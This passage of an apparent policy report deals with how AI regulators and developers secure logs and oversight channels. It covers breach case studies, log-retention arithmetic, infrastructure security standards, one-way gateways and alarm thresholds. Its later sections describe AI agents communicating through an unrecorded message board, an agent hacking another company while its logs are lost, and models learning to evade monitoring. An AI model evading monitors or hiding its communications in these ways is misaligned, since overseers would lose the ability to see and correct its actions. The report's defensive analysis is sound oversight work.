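The March breach was larger. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, traces it with high confidence to Trivy, a tool that organisations use to scan their software for security flaws. Attackers had planted malicious code in a version of Trivy, and the Commission installed it through its normal updates. The breach then unfolded over 12 days:

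| Date (March 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 | The attackers obtain a secret key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, search for more keys and begin exploring |
| 24 | The Commission's security centre receives alerts about possible misuse of the account and unusually heavy network traffic |
| 25 | The Commission informs CERT-EU and disables the stolen key and a new one that the attackers had made |
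| 27 | The Commission announces the breach |
| 28 | An extortion group, ShinyHunters, publishes the stolen data |
| 31 | The Commission begins meetings with the affected users of its web hosting service |

The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes unpacked, from the service that hosts public websites on europa.eu. The data concerned up to 71 of the service's clients, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. CERT-EU confirmed that the data included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing emails, mostly automatic notifications. The attackers did not alter any websites or take them offline. The Commission said that its internal systems were unaffected.

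No evidence published so far shows that either breach exposed AI Act files, but CERT-EU was still analysing the stolen databases when it gave its account, so they may have contained some. The Commission also held fewer such files in March than it will in future, because its powers to inspect general-purpose models began only in August.

The stolen key had management rights over other Commission cloud accounts, so the attackers could have moved into them, although CERT-EU found no sign that they did. An AI archive should therefore keep confidential records in accounts that no key to a public website can open. The Commission noticed the intruders itself within five days, whereas the OCC took about 20 months and needed Microsoft's help. Even so, the attackers took 340 gigabytes from the Commission, as much as the hypothetical developer's event log produces in 34 days.

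### Older cases

In January 2024, intruders broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a portal run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used it to submit security plans, assessments of their own weaknesses, and the names of people to be checked against a terrorism watchlist. CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruders had copied any of it. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire the previous July, so plants no longer had to submit anything, but their earlier submissions were still in the portal. A law that creates an AI archive should specify what happens to its contents if the programme ends.

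In 2016, hackers stole unpublished company results from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system. EDGAR accepted test filings so that companies could check their formatting, and some companies put real results in them, which the hackers copied. Traders used the stolen results to deal in shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million, according to charges the SEC brought in 2019. They had to act quickly because the information was worthless to them once the companies had published it. A report of a serious flaw in a leading AI model could be equally valuable to a trader for a few hours. Test systems for AI reporting should reject genuine reports or have the same protection as the real system.

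In 2020, attackers broke into the European Medicines Agency's systems and stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines that the agency was assessing. Some of these documents appeared online in January 2021. The agency said that the attackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The agency's own copies were intact, but the public could not see them.

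Someone could do the same with an AI agent's transcript, adding a line in which the agent appears to plan an attack. If the regulator publishes a hash of every document it receives, anyone can tell that an altered file doesn't match, but a thief can also use the list to prove that an unaltered file is genuine. The regulator can avoid this by publishing only the top hash of a Merkle tree, then releasing the proof for one document when it decides that the public needs to know which version is real.

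### How much an intruder can read

Deleting old records limits how much an intruder can take. If an archive keeps each record for R days, an intruder can read the last R days of records on arrival. Each day the intruder stays undetected exposes another day's records, so an intrusion that goes undetected for D days exposes R + D days of records in total.

The OCC's intruders were present for about 620 days, counting from the start of June 2023. If an AI regulator with an intruder like that kept records for five years (1,825 days), the intruder could read 2,445 days of them. Cutting retention to 90 days would reduce this to 710 days. The last column assumes the hypothetical developer's 10 gigabytes a day:

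| Records kept (R) | Intruder present (D) | Days exposed (R + D) | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,825 days | 620 days | 2,445 | 24.5 terabytes |
| 90 days | 620 days | 710 | 7.1 terabytes |
| 1,825 days | 30 days | 1,855 | 18.6 terabytes |
| 90 days | 30 days | 120 | 1.2 terabytes |

Shorter retention removes 71 per cent of the exposure. Shortening it further would help little, because 620 of the remaining 710 days come from records that arrived after the intruder did, and these would be exposed even if the archive deleted its records every day. Only earlier detection reduces those 620 days. But detection alone does not protect records already in the archive, so an intruder caught after a month in a five-year archive has still had access to more than five years of records.

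R has to include backups. If a regulator deletes records after 90 days but keeps backups for a year where the intruder can reach them, R can be as high as 455 days. The formula also gives every day's records equal weight, although the EDGAR thieves needed only the newest ones.

Keeping records only briefly conflicts with enforcement, because the EU's AI Office has five years to punish an infringement. The regulator can meet both needs by keeping only the last 90 days of records on connected machines and moving older ones to drives in a vault. An intruder who stays on the network for D days then sees 90 + D days of records, and an official who needs a record from three years ago waits a day for someone to fetch it. Alternatively, the older records can stay with the developer if the regulator can detect changes to them.

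### Where to keep the records

The choice of who holds the records affects both what a thief can steal and what the company can hide.

| Design | What a break-in at the regulator exposes | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Central archive: the regulator holds full copies | R + D days of records from every developer | Whatever it left out before sending; nothing afterwards |
| Records stay with the company, and officials query them there | Officials' notes, saved results and any working login | Records that it alters or deletes, or leaves out of query results |
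| Split: the company holds the records and the regulator holds only hashes | Hashes, which reveal little beyond the timing and volume of records | Records that it never logged, refuses to produce or destroys; it cannot change a logged record unnoticed |

Banks favour the second design. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, a paper from the securities industry group SIFMA, argues that direct file transfers create significant risks and should be replaced by access that the firm controls, through its own applications, screen-sharing or visits. The security argument is sound, because an attacker would have to break into each firm separately instead of into one regulator that holds every firm's files. But the firm can also see what the examiner looks up, and the regulator has no earlier copy to compare with the version on the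 screen. The lack of an earlier copy matters more for AI developers than for banks, because a bank's customers and counterparties have records of the same transactions.

Adding hashes fixes most of that weakness and takes very little storage. If the developer sends one 32-byte top hash a minute, five years of hashes take up 84 megabytes, compared with about 18 terabytes for the logs. An intruder who copied the hashes would learn almost nothing, but one who altered them could make the developer's genuine log fail its check and look like a forgery. The witnesses' countersigned copies would show whether the hashes or the log had changed.

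The split works only if the developer has to keep records for as long as the regulator might need them, which the EU's six-month minimum does not ensure. A developer may also go bankrupt, and a buyer or liquidator will have little interest in keeping old logs.

Full copies also make it easier to compare companies, but a regulator needs only incident reports for this, not every command that every agent has run. FinCEN keeps a central database because investigators need to search reports from many banks at once, and a regulator looking for the same failure in several developers' models has a similar need. Incident reports are few, and short enough to store centrally with strong protection.

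It would therefore be sensible to keep incident reports in a central archive, leave event logs with the developers, and have the regulator hold hashes of the logs. When an incident occurs, the regulator would copy the full logs for the relevant period and keep them offline until the case ends. Fourteen days of the hypothetical developer's log take up 140 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of a five-year archive. These measures would not have protected the OCC's emails, so officials' notes and messages about a case need the same storage rules as the evidence.

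### The rules that bind regulators

Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 sets cybersecurity duties for EU institutions, including the Commission and therefore the AI Office. Each institution must assess its risks, adopt security measures and keep a cybersecurity plan. It must also notify CERT-EU of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The Commission appears to have done this in March. A board of representatives from the institutions monitors compliance. It can issue warnings, recommend an audit, or recommend that other bodies temporarily stop sending data to an institution that fails to comply, but it cannot impose fines. The regulation does not cover national authorities, which mostly fall under the national laws that implement NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive.

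In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires federal agencies to run a security programme and undergo an independent review every year, usually by the inspector general. An agency must also tell Congress about a "major incident" within seven days of having reasonable grounds to conclude that one has occurred. A major incident is roughly one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence or similar interests.

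| Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | CERT-EU | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Yes |
| EU institutions, if personal data leak | European Data Protection Supervisor | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Yes |
| US federal agencies | Congress | 7 days after reasonable grounds to conclude that the incident is major | Yes |
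| US bank regulators | Affected banks | 72 hours after identifying them | No |
| US banks | Their regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | Yes |

None of the binding deadlines for public bodies requires them to tell a company that its records have been stolen. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the information they receive, but it sets no deadline for telling the company either. Data protection law fills this gap only when the stolen files contain personal data, and a description of how to get past a model's safeguards may contain none. The developer has the most urgent need to know, because it may have to fix the weakness before the thief uses it.

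The American deadline also depends on when the agency judges its own breach to be major. The OCC discovered the intrusion on 12 February, classified it as major on 7 April and told Congress the next day. By its own account of when it reached that conclusion, it reported six days before the deadline.

FISMA's yearly reviews did not prevent the breach either. They test selected systems, and an agency can have a complete set of security policies and still have one forgotten account. A better test would be to hire specialists to attack the archive each year and publish how long the agency took to notice them, which would give the public an estimate of D.

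The duties also depend on which government holds the records. FISMA does not generally cover state agencies, so California's own rules determine how its Office of Emergency Services must protect the risk summaries it receives. A foreign intelligence service would find those summaries just as useful as if a federal agency held them.

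## Security rules from critical infrastructure and how far they fit

FISMA's yearly reviews measure federal agencies against NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. One control, AU-9, requires agencies to protect the logs themselves, a requirement missing from both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Power companies, nuclear plants, banks and cloud companies have similar rules, and AI lawmakers could copy much of the wording. But the people who wrote these rules mostly assumed an operator trying to keep intruders out. An AI regulator also has to plan for a company, or an AI agent, that tries to falsify the record.

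### Rules that protect the log itself

Under AU-9, an agency must protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert designated staff when it detects any of these. The requirements increase with the harm a system failure could cause. For moderate-impact systems, only a selected group of administrators may manage the logging. For high-impact systems, the agency must also protect its logs with cryptography and regularly copy them to a physically separate system. Write-once storage and a second person's approval for deletions are optional.

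The EU has two comparable texts. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, made under the NIS2 directive, covers cloud companies, data centres, search engines, social networks and several other digital businesses. These companies must back up their logs and protect them from unauthorised access or changes. Where appropriate, the logs must show when anyone starts, stops or pauses logging. The companies must also check, independently of the systems being monitored, that their logging works, and synchronise their clocks where feasible. Synchronised clocks would prevent many false alarms when an inspector compares a log with outside records.

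Since January 2025, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 has required banks and other financial firms to protect log data against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access in storage, in transit and, where relevant, in use. Firms must also be able to detect when the logging system fails. Adding these two duties to Article 12 of the AI Act would give high-risk AI systems most of the protection they now lack.

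An AI developer that sells access to its models online may already count as a cloud company under NIS2, although the regulation was not written with AI agents in mind. If so, it must log network traffic and administrators' actions, possibly including the actions of agents it uses only internally. The regulation does not require it to log what a model was asked to do or which safety alerts the model set off. Both EU texts also let the company choose how long to keep its logs.

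### The North American electricity standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day. The strictest duties apply to systems whose failure would do the most damage, which NERC classes as high or medium impact.

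#### Event logs

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires operators to log successful logins, failed attempts and any malicious code they detect, and to set up an alert for when logging fails. Operators must keep the logs of high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres for 90 days where technically feasible. For high-impact systems, they must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days.

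The failure alert would suit AI oversight well if it also went to the regulator, but the 90-day log retention period would be too short. Intruders were in the OCC's systems for about 620 days, so by the time anyone noticed them, a log kept for 90 days would have held no record of their arrival.

#### The network perimeter

Operators must put important systems inside a defined network boundary. NERC's *CIP-005-8*, the next version of the perimeter standard, requires them to allow only the communications they need, document why they need them, and deny everything else. The version now in force also requires operators to know when a supplier is logged in remotely and to be able to cut the connection.

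An assessor with a remote login to an AI developer's systems is in much the same position as that supplier. The developer needs a way to end the session if the login has been stolen, but could also use it to end an inspection that was going badly. An AI version of the rule should therefore require the developer to tell the regulator immediately whenever it cuts someone off, and to give the reason.

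#### Protected information

NERC's *CIP-011-3* (2021) requires operators to identify information that could help someone attack the grid, handle it securely, and make it unrecoverable before they reuse or discard the equipment that holds it. In 2018, under an earlier version of this duty, NERC imposed a $2.7 million penalty on a utility later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric. A contractor had copied records of more than 30,000 pieces of equipment to its own network, where anyone on the internet could read them for 70 days. The same duty would fit AI developers, assessors and regulators with little change.

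#### Links between organisations

NERC's *CIP-012-2* covers live data that control centres send to each other. Of the electricity standards, it is the closest match for a link between a developer and a regulator, because the two ends may belong to different organisations. When they do, each operator's plan must state who is responsible for which protection. The plan must also cover unauthorised disclosure and modification of the data, and loss of the link. The duties on loss and recovery apply from July 2026, according to *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity* by Texas RE, the body that oversees compliance in Texas. NERC's *CIP-012-2 Technical Rationale* explains that the standard applies even to low-impact control centres because the data are so sensitive.

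A 2019 incident shows why losing a link matters. An attacker used a known flaw to make firewalls at an American wind and solar company restart repeatedly over about ten hours. Each restart cut the control centre's contact with some of its sites for up to five minutes. No customers lost power, but the operator could not see what was happening at those sites.

#### Monitoring inside the perimeter

An intruder who gets past the boundary may go unnoticed for months. NERC's *CIP-015-1* therefore requires operators to watch traffic inside it, look for anomalies and decide what to do about them. They must also protect the monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or modification. However, they only have to keep data about activity they themselves consider anomalous, and only until they have dealt with it.

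In Order 907, published in the Federal Register (2025), FERC directed NERC to extend the monitoring to the systems that control electronic and physical access, which often sit outside the perimeter. According to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2025), one commenter described these as "only monitoring systems", and the drafters replied that the systems also control the protections around the grid's computers. An AI developer should likewise monitor its log server, since someone who controls that server can hide an attack on the developer's other systems.

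### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, organises these protections around zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a set of connections between zones. The hypothetical developer could have four zones:

- the servers where its agents work;
- the recorder and log storage;
- the review server that officials use;
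- the office network.

It would then need a conduit from the agents' servers to the recorder and another from log storage to the review server. The office network would have no route to the logs. An inspector could examine two conduits closely, which is far more practical than examining 1,250 servers.

Each zone has a target security level. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental misuse, and level 4 against a skilled, determined attacker with extensive resources. The series calls for protection of logs from level 2 and write-once storage at level 4. But the levels rank attackers by skill, resources and motivation, and none of them covers the owner, whose managers can order staff to open the log storage without needing any skill.

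### Nuclear plants and one-way gateways

The American rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, is more demanding than most electricity standards. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a regularly updated but unofficial online copy of the rule, requires "high assurance" that a plant's safety, security and emergency systems can withstand cyber attack. The plant must keep these systems available and protect the integrity and confidentiality of their data. It must also submit a security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval and keep records of its compliance until the licence ends.

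Advance approval would be useful in AI because a regulator that had approved a developer's logging plan would know which machines should have a recorder, and could tell an undisclosed gap in recording from one it had accepted.

One-way gateways appear in the NRC's guidance, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), but not in the rule itself. The guidance sets out one acceptable way to comply. Its model design has five security levels, with safety systems at the top, and data can flow only outwards from the two highest levels.

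#### How a gateway works

A firewall is software that decides which messages to let through, so a flaw or a stolen password can open it. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, has no physical path back:

1. A server on the sending side collects the records. It also sends the replies that ordinary network software expects, because the real recipient cannot.
2. A light source sends the data down an optical fibre.
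3. A detector at the other end receives the light. It has no light source, so it cannot send anything back.
4. A second server rebuilds the records and passes them to the archive.

The sender never learns whether a record arrived. If the link lost one record in a million at random, the hypothetical developer would lose 10 of its 10 million records a day. Sending every record twice would reduce that to about one record every 274 years, but only if the losses were independent. A receiver may be down for several minutes and miss both copies, so the second should be sent some hours later. Sequence numbers would reveal any remaining gaps. Resending the whole day's 10 gigabytes over a 100-megabit link would take about 13 minutes.

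#### What it stops

An attacker who takes over the regulator's archive cannot use the feed to reach the developer's systems. This removes the main danger of a permanent connection and makes a continuous feed much easier for a developer to accept. A second gateway, between the agents' servers and the log storage, would let agents' records in but prevent agents from reading the stored log or seeing how the storage responds to an attack.

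A gateway does not check whether the data are true. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while replaying normal readings to the operators. A gateway would have passed those readings on. Nor does a gateway protect the archive from a malicious file or from theft by someone who already has access.

Data can also leak out through the permitted direction. The developer's log uses an average of about 0.93 megabits a second. If the gateway were limited to 2 megabits a second, smuggling out one terabyte of model weights through the spare capacity would take about 86 days. A speed limit gives the developer time to notice a leak, though it would also slow the resending of lost records.

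#### Why it does not suit interactive testing

An assessor who tests a model interactively reads each answer before choosing the next question, so data has to flow both ways. A second gateway in the opposite direction would restore a route for an attacker. Having the assessor work on site and send only the results through the gateway would be safer. Staff could also load a fixed set of questions from a drive they have checked, but an assessor looking for unexpected weaknesses usually cannot write all the questions in advance.

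### Which rules transfer

The table separates parts of a rule where they transfer differently.

| Rule | Threat addressed | Channel stage | Transfer to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-005: perimeter | Outsiders reaching important systems | Storage; opening by remote login | With changes: tell the regulator when a session is cut off |
| CIP-007: logs and failure alerts | Unnoticed break-ins | Creation | With changes: record agents' actions and send alerts outside the company |
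| CIP-007: 90-day retention | Loss of recent evidence | Storage | Not at all: too short |
| CIP-011: protected information | Theft of information useful to attackers | Storage, opening and archive | Directly |
| CIP-012: links | Interception, alteration or loss of a link | Transmission | Directly |
| CIP-015: protection of monitoring data | Intruders covering their tracks | Storage | With changes: guard against the company's managers too |
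| CIP-015: operator chooses what to keep | None; limits storage costs | Storage | Not at all |
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Attacks on safety and security systems | Creation and storage | With changes: the approved plan covers logging |
| One-way gateways | Attacks that travel back along a feed | Transmission | Directly for log feeds; not at all for interactive tests |
| NIS2 Regulation 2024/2690 | Unnoticed incidents and altered logs | Creation and storage | With changes: add agents' actions and a fixed retention period |
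| Financial Regulation 2024/1774 | Tampering and silent logging failures | Creation, storage and transmission | Directly, apart from retention |
| IEC 62443 | Intruders moving between systems | Every stage inside the developer | With changes: treat the owner as a possible attacker |
| NIST AU-9 | Tampering by users or administrators | Storage and archive | Directly for regulators; for developers, deletions need outside approval |

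### Do the rules work?

There is little public evidence on how well these rules work. FERC staff have led several audits of power companies in most years since 2016 and publish the lessons without naming the companies. The audits have generally found that most procedures met the standards, alongside some possible violations. This is evidence that companies mostly follow the rules, but not that the rules prevent break-ins.

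The largest known penalty under the NERC security standards is $10 million, imposed in 2019 for 127 violations. NERC considered 13 of them serious and cited a lack of management engagement as one of the causes. The press identified the company as Duke Energy, whose 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, so the penalty equalled less than four hours' revenue. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept the details of such cases confidential because they could help attackers, so researchers cannot compare the security records of companies that broke the rules with those of companies that did not.

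Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that only 46 per cent of the environments the company assessed had adequate network monitoring. This gives a rough idea of conditions before internal monitoring becomes compulsory, but Dragos' customers are not a random sample, and the company sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits from a low figure. Comparing the figure with a repeat assessment after the standard takes effect would be more informative than the figure alone.

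The best study of whether compulsion improves security comes from health care. In 2014, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson examined security spending and breaches at American health care organisations. Those that invested before they had a breach went on to have fewer security failures than those that invested afterwards. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This may be because organisations under pressure buy whatever satisfies the inspector, or because those under the most pressure had worse security to begin with.

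Costs are better documented, mainly because governments have to estimate them. The European Commission expected companies newly covered by NIS2 to increase their security spending by up to 22 per cent in the first years. For nuclear plants, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to loosen a wide range of rules and estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. These savings also come from changes to rules on drug testing, guards and staff fatigue, so they are a poor guide to the cost of cybersecurity alone.

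Cost is a weaker objection for frontier AI developers than for a small power company, because the developers are few and rich and much of the equipment discussed here is cheap.

### Paperwork and ageing rules

Critics often complain that these rules reward documentation more than security, and the standard on protected information supports that complaint. NERC treats a company that wrote an information protection programme but never implemented it as a less severe case than one that did neither, even though the files are unprotected at both companies.

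Companies can also rearrange their systems to escape a rule. *Nuclear Industry Cyber Security Regulation 5.71* (2010), an industry blog post, reports that many utilities disconnected systems from certain networks so that they would not count as critical under the electricity standards. Disconnecting a system can make it safer but can also leave it unmonitored. If a rule applied only above a certain amount of computing power, AI developers could similarly avoid it by splitting their work into smaller units.

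Defenders of the rules reply that an auditor who visits every few years needs something in writing to compare with what staff do. Routine duties also address real causes of trouble. In 2019, the wind and solar company's firewalls lacked an update that would have fixed the flaw, and NERC's rule that operators check for security updates every 35 days did not cover those low-impact sites. I find this the better argument for keeping a written minimum, provided that inspectors test whether it works.

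#### Twelve years to change a standard

The complaint about age is harder to answer. Virtualization lets one physical machine run many software versions of a computer, and it was already common when NERC began revising its standards to accommodate it:

- March 2016: A NERC committee approves the request for a revision, according to the timeline in NERC's *CIP-007-7* (2023), a late draft.
- May 2024: NERC's board adopts the revised logging standard.
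- March 2026: FERC approves it along with ten others, in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).
- July 2028: The new standards take effect, although companies can adopt them earlier.

NERC's *CIP-007-7*, as adopted, will be partly out of date when it takes effect. It sets a minimum of eight characters where a password is the only protection. It also requires a mix of character types where possible, and a new password at least every 15 months. NIST has advised against mandatory character mixes and routine password changes since 2017, because people respond by choosing predictable passwords.

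Nuclear guidance has aged too. The NRC's guide was 13 years old when the agency first revised it in 2023, according to Utility Dive. A draft of the second revision followed in June 2026 (NRC, *Draft Regulatory Guides*, 2026).

Putting a security rule into effect can take longer than drafting it. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, shows that NERC's board adopted the extension of internal monitoring in June 2026, a year after FERC asked for it. FERC approved it in August, but Dragos reports that it will not apply in full until October 2031, because operators need time to install equipment at scattered sites, sometimes during planned outages. AI developers replace software much faster than grid operators replace substation hardware, so an AI regulator could reasonably set deadlines of months rather than years.

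#### The price of flexibility

Rules that set a goal and leave the method to the company stay current longer, but they also give the company more room to excuse itself. For example, NERC's revised standards contain the phrase "per system capability", which lets an operator skip a requirement its equipment cannot meet. The operator chooses its own substitute, and the proposed standards did not require it to report this to anyone.

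FERC objected that this would remove transparency and meaningful oversight. It approved the standards but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require companies to report each use of the exception, and send FERC anonymous totals every year. Companies still do not need prior approval. These rules are a good model for AI logging, where a developer will sometimes have a valid reason for a new system's failure to record a required event. But the AI regulator should see individual reports as well as totals, because one exception at one developer could cover the most important system.

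The NRC is also moving toward performance-based rules for nuclear plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". A newer rule for plants licensed under a different framework already scales protection to the consequences of an attack. It requires "reasonable assurance" rather than the older rule's "high assurance", according to eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*.

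The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the wider proposal aims to save reactor owners money and would leave plants more exposed to terrorist attack. The objection is mainly about physical security, but any performance-based rule is only as strict as its test of performance, and an agency under orders to reduce burdens may not set a strict test.

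### An operator that wants to mislead

All these rules leave important decisions to the operator. Suppose that the hypothetical developer follows the electricity standards exactly, and one of its agents breaks into another company:

1. The network monitor picks up the connection. The developer decides that it was part of an authorised test and therefore not anomalous, so it does not have to keep the data.
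2. The agent used its own valid account, so the login records look normal. The developer deletes them after 90 days.
3. The recorder could not capture one kind of command that the agent used. The developer relies on the exception for system capability and chooses a substitute that captures less.
4. An auditor arrives two years later and finds the right procedures, settings and signatures.

The auditor cannot tell whether the first decision was honest, because the evidence is gone. FERC's new reporting requirement might draw attention to the third step, but it would not recover the missing data.

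Leaving these decisions to a power company is less dangerous. A power company that wrongly dismisses signs of an intruder may cause a blackout and lose money, so it has its own reasons to keep a good log. NERC can therefore rely heavily on companies to report their own violations, and its risk ratings reflect this. NERC gives a medium rating to a failure to monitor the internal network and a lower rating to a failure to protect the monitoring data from deletion. An AI regulator would probably want to reverse that order, since a company that deletes the data may be hiding something worse than poor monitoring.

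The contrast has limits, because operators of critical infrastructure sometimes mislead regulators too. In 2020, the NRC proposed fining the Tennessee Valley Authority $903,471 over a reactor start-up in 2015. The NRC found that, among other violations, the company had given it incomplete and inaccurate information. Nuclear rules also require plants to prepare for an attack by an insider, but this means someone working against the plant, and the plant's management runs the defences.

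#### Rules that distrust the firm

Financial record-keeping rules are a closer precedent than financial cybersecurity rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 sets out how brokers must store records that may later be evidence against them. A broker that keeps records electronically must either use write-once storage or keep an audit trail from which an inspector can recreate any record that someone changed or deleted. An outside party or a designated senior executive must also commit to giving the regulator access if the broker does not.

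An AI law could adopt all of this. The outside party would be especially useful if a developer went bankrupt or refused to cooperate, and a senior executive at the same company would be a poor substitute.

Even this rule has a large gap, because it cannot protect messages that were never recorded. From 2021, American regulators fined financial firms more than $2 billion in total because staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and other private channels that the firms did not record. AI agents could likewise communicate through a channel the recorder does not cover, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. Storage rules therefore need an accompanying duty to find and close unrecorded channels.

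#### When the user is an AI agent

Ordinary security rules are also written as if a system that passes its login check will do what its owner intends. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, from the regional grid oversight body ReliabilityFirst, points out that a new NERC standard requires operators to authenticate each "user" but does not define the word. A user could be a person, an operations centre or an AI agent.

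Authentication identifies which agent has logged in, but does not stop that agent from misusing access it is allowed to have. AU-9's limit on who may manage logs still works against such misuse, provided no agent is among the administrators. Write-once storage and one-way gateways also still work, because neither depends on the agent's intentions. The duty to review logs every 15 days is much weaker against an agent that can finish an attack within hours, and weaker still if another copy of the same model does the reviewing.

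## Detecting a compromised channel and keeping oversight going

An agent that can finish an attack within hours needs the log to fail for only that long. So when a developer's feed stops reporting activity, the regulator has to find out quickly whether there is no activity to report or the reports aren't arriving.

People can mistake a filter that is off for one that has nothing to catch, sometimes for months, because neither raises alarms. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's disclosure, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

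### Signs that a feed is working

The simplest check is to have the hypothetical developer's recorder send a signed message every minute with the latest top hash and record count. The alarm for a missing message has to be at the regulator's end, because a recorder that has lost power cannot report the failure.

These messages show that the recorder is running, but it may still be missing events. To check for this, the regulator can compare the number of records with a forecast for that hour of the week. For example, if Anthropic's filters had wrongly flagged even one contractor chat in a million, 133 million chats would have produced about 133 flags, so a count of zero would have looked odd.

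An inspector can also plant test records by sending requests with known wording at known times, from accounts that look like ordinary customers', and checking that they appear correctly in the log. Some should be harmless requests that ought to set off a safety alert, to test whether the alert reaches a person. As with sampling, about 300 test records would probably expose a fault that loses 1 per cent of events at random. The inspector should give a witness the hash of the test list beforehand, so that nobody can later accuse the inspector of inventing a test.

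The tests fail if the developer can recognise them, because it could then record those requests perfectly and drop others. They are also harder to arrange for agents that only employees can use. An embedded assessor could give such an agent a harmless task without telling the team that runs the log.

A second source, such as the network provider's traffic count, helps explain a change in log volume. If log volume and traffic both fall on a public holiday, the developer's systems are probably just quiet.

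| Signed messages | Log volume | Test records | Second source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Low | All arrive | Also low | The system is quiet |
| Missing | None | Missing | Normal | The link or recorder has failed, or someone has cut it off |
| On time | Low | Some missing | Normal | The recorder is losing or discarding events |
| On time | Normal | Missing | Normal | Someone is substituting records, or the tests took a route that the recorder does not cover |
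| Missing | None | Missing | None | The whole site is down |

None of these patterns can separate an accident from sabotage. They tell the regulator where to send someone.

### Setting the alarm

Suppose that restarts and network faults interrupt the developer's signed messages 200 times a year, for four minutes on average, and that long interruptions are much rarer than short ones (an exponential distribution). The number that last longer than T minutes is then 200 × e^(−T/4). A short threshold produces many false alarms, while a long one lets someone suppress the feed for longer without setting off the alarm:

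| Silence before the alarm | False alarms a year | Events during the longest silence that raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 121 | 14,000 |
| 5 minutes | 57 | 35,000 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 104,000 |
| 30 minutes | About one every nine years | 208,000 |

The developer can use two thresholds. After two minutes, software could hold back the agents' most dangerous commands, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It could wait until 15 minutes have passed to wake someone up, because staff who get 121 false alarms a year will soon stop hurrying to answer them.

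Volume alarms involve a similar choice. Suppose that the hourly count varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 8 per cent, in the familiar bell-shaped pattern, and that someone suppresses a fifth of all events:

| Alarm when volume is below forecast by | False alarms a year | Chance of noticing within an hour | Chance of noticing within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 199 | 69% | Almost 100% |
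| 24% | 12 | 31% | Almost 100% |
| 32% | About one every four years | 7% | 81% |

The middle setting seems best here, although the figures in the last column are optimistic because they assume that each hour is independent. An unusually busy day could hide the loss for all 24 hours.

If one of the developer's 1,250 servers stopped recording, the total count would fall by 0.08 per cent, which is too little for an alarm on the total to detect at any setting. Each server should therefore send its own signed message. Servers should not also have their own volume alarms, because at the middle setting the 1,250 alarms would produce about 40 false alarms a day.

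### Testing the channel independently

The developer chooses many of these settings and has an interest in reporting that they work, so someone else should test them. A model may learn during training to evade the monitoring system, and outsiders can check for this only with deep access to the company's internal systems (METR, 2026). Apollo Research adds that risk depends partly on whether a company monitors all the places where it uses its models.

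Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models, how it evaluates that monitoring, and what the limitations are. METR's review of the internal version is the most informative public judgement so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

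Jurkovic and colleagues reached this view by reading a report, without testing the monitoring, and outsiders cannot see the examples. However, Anthropic could have vetoed the review but published it without redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. The review is good evidence that a regulator should not judge a developer's monitoring from public documents alone.

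In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR went further by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Assessors of monitoring could do the same, so readers know how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust.

Later tests should be more direct because OpenAI is letting its embedded assessors examine its monitoring systems. Apollo Research will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved.

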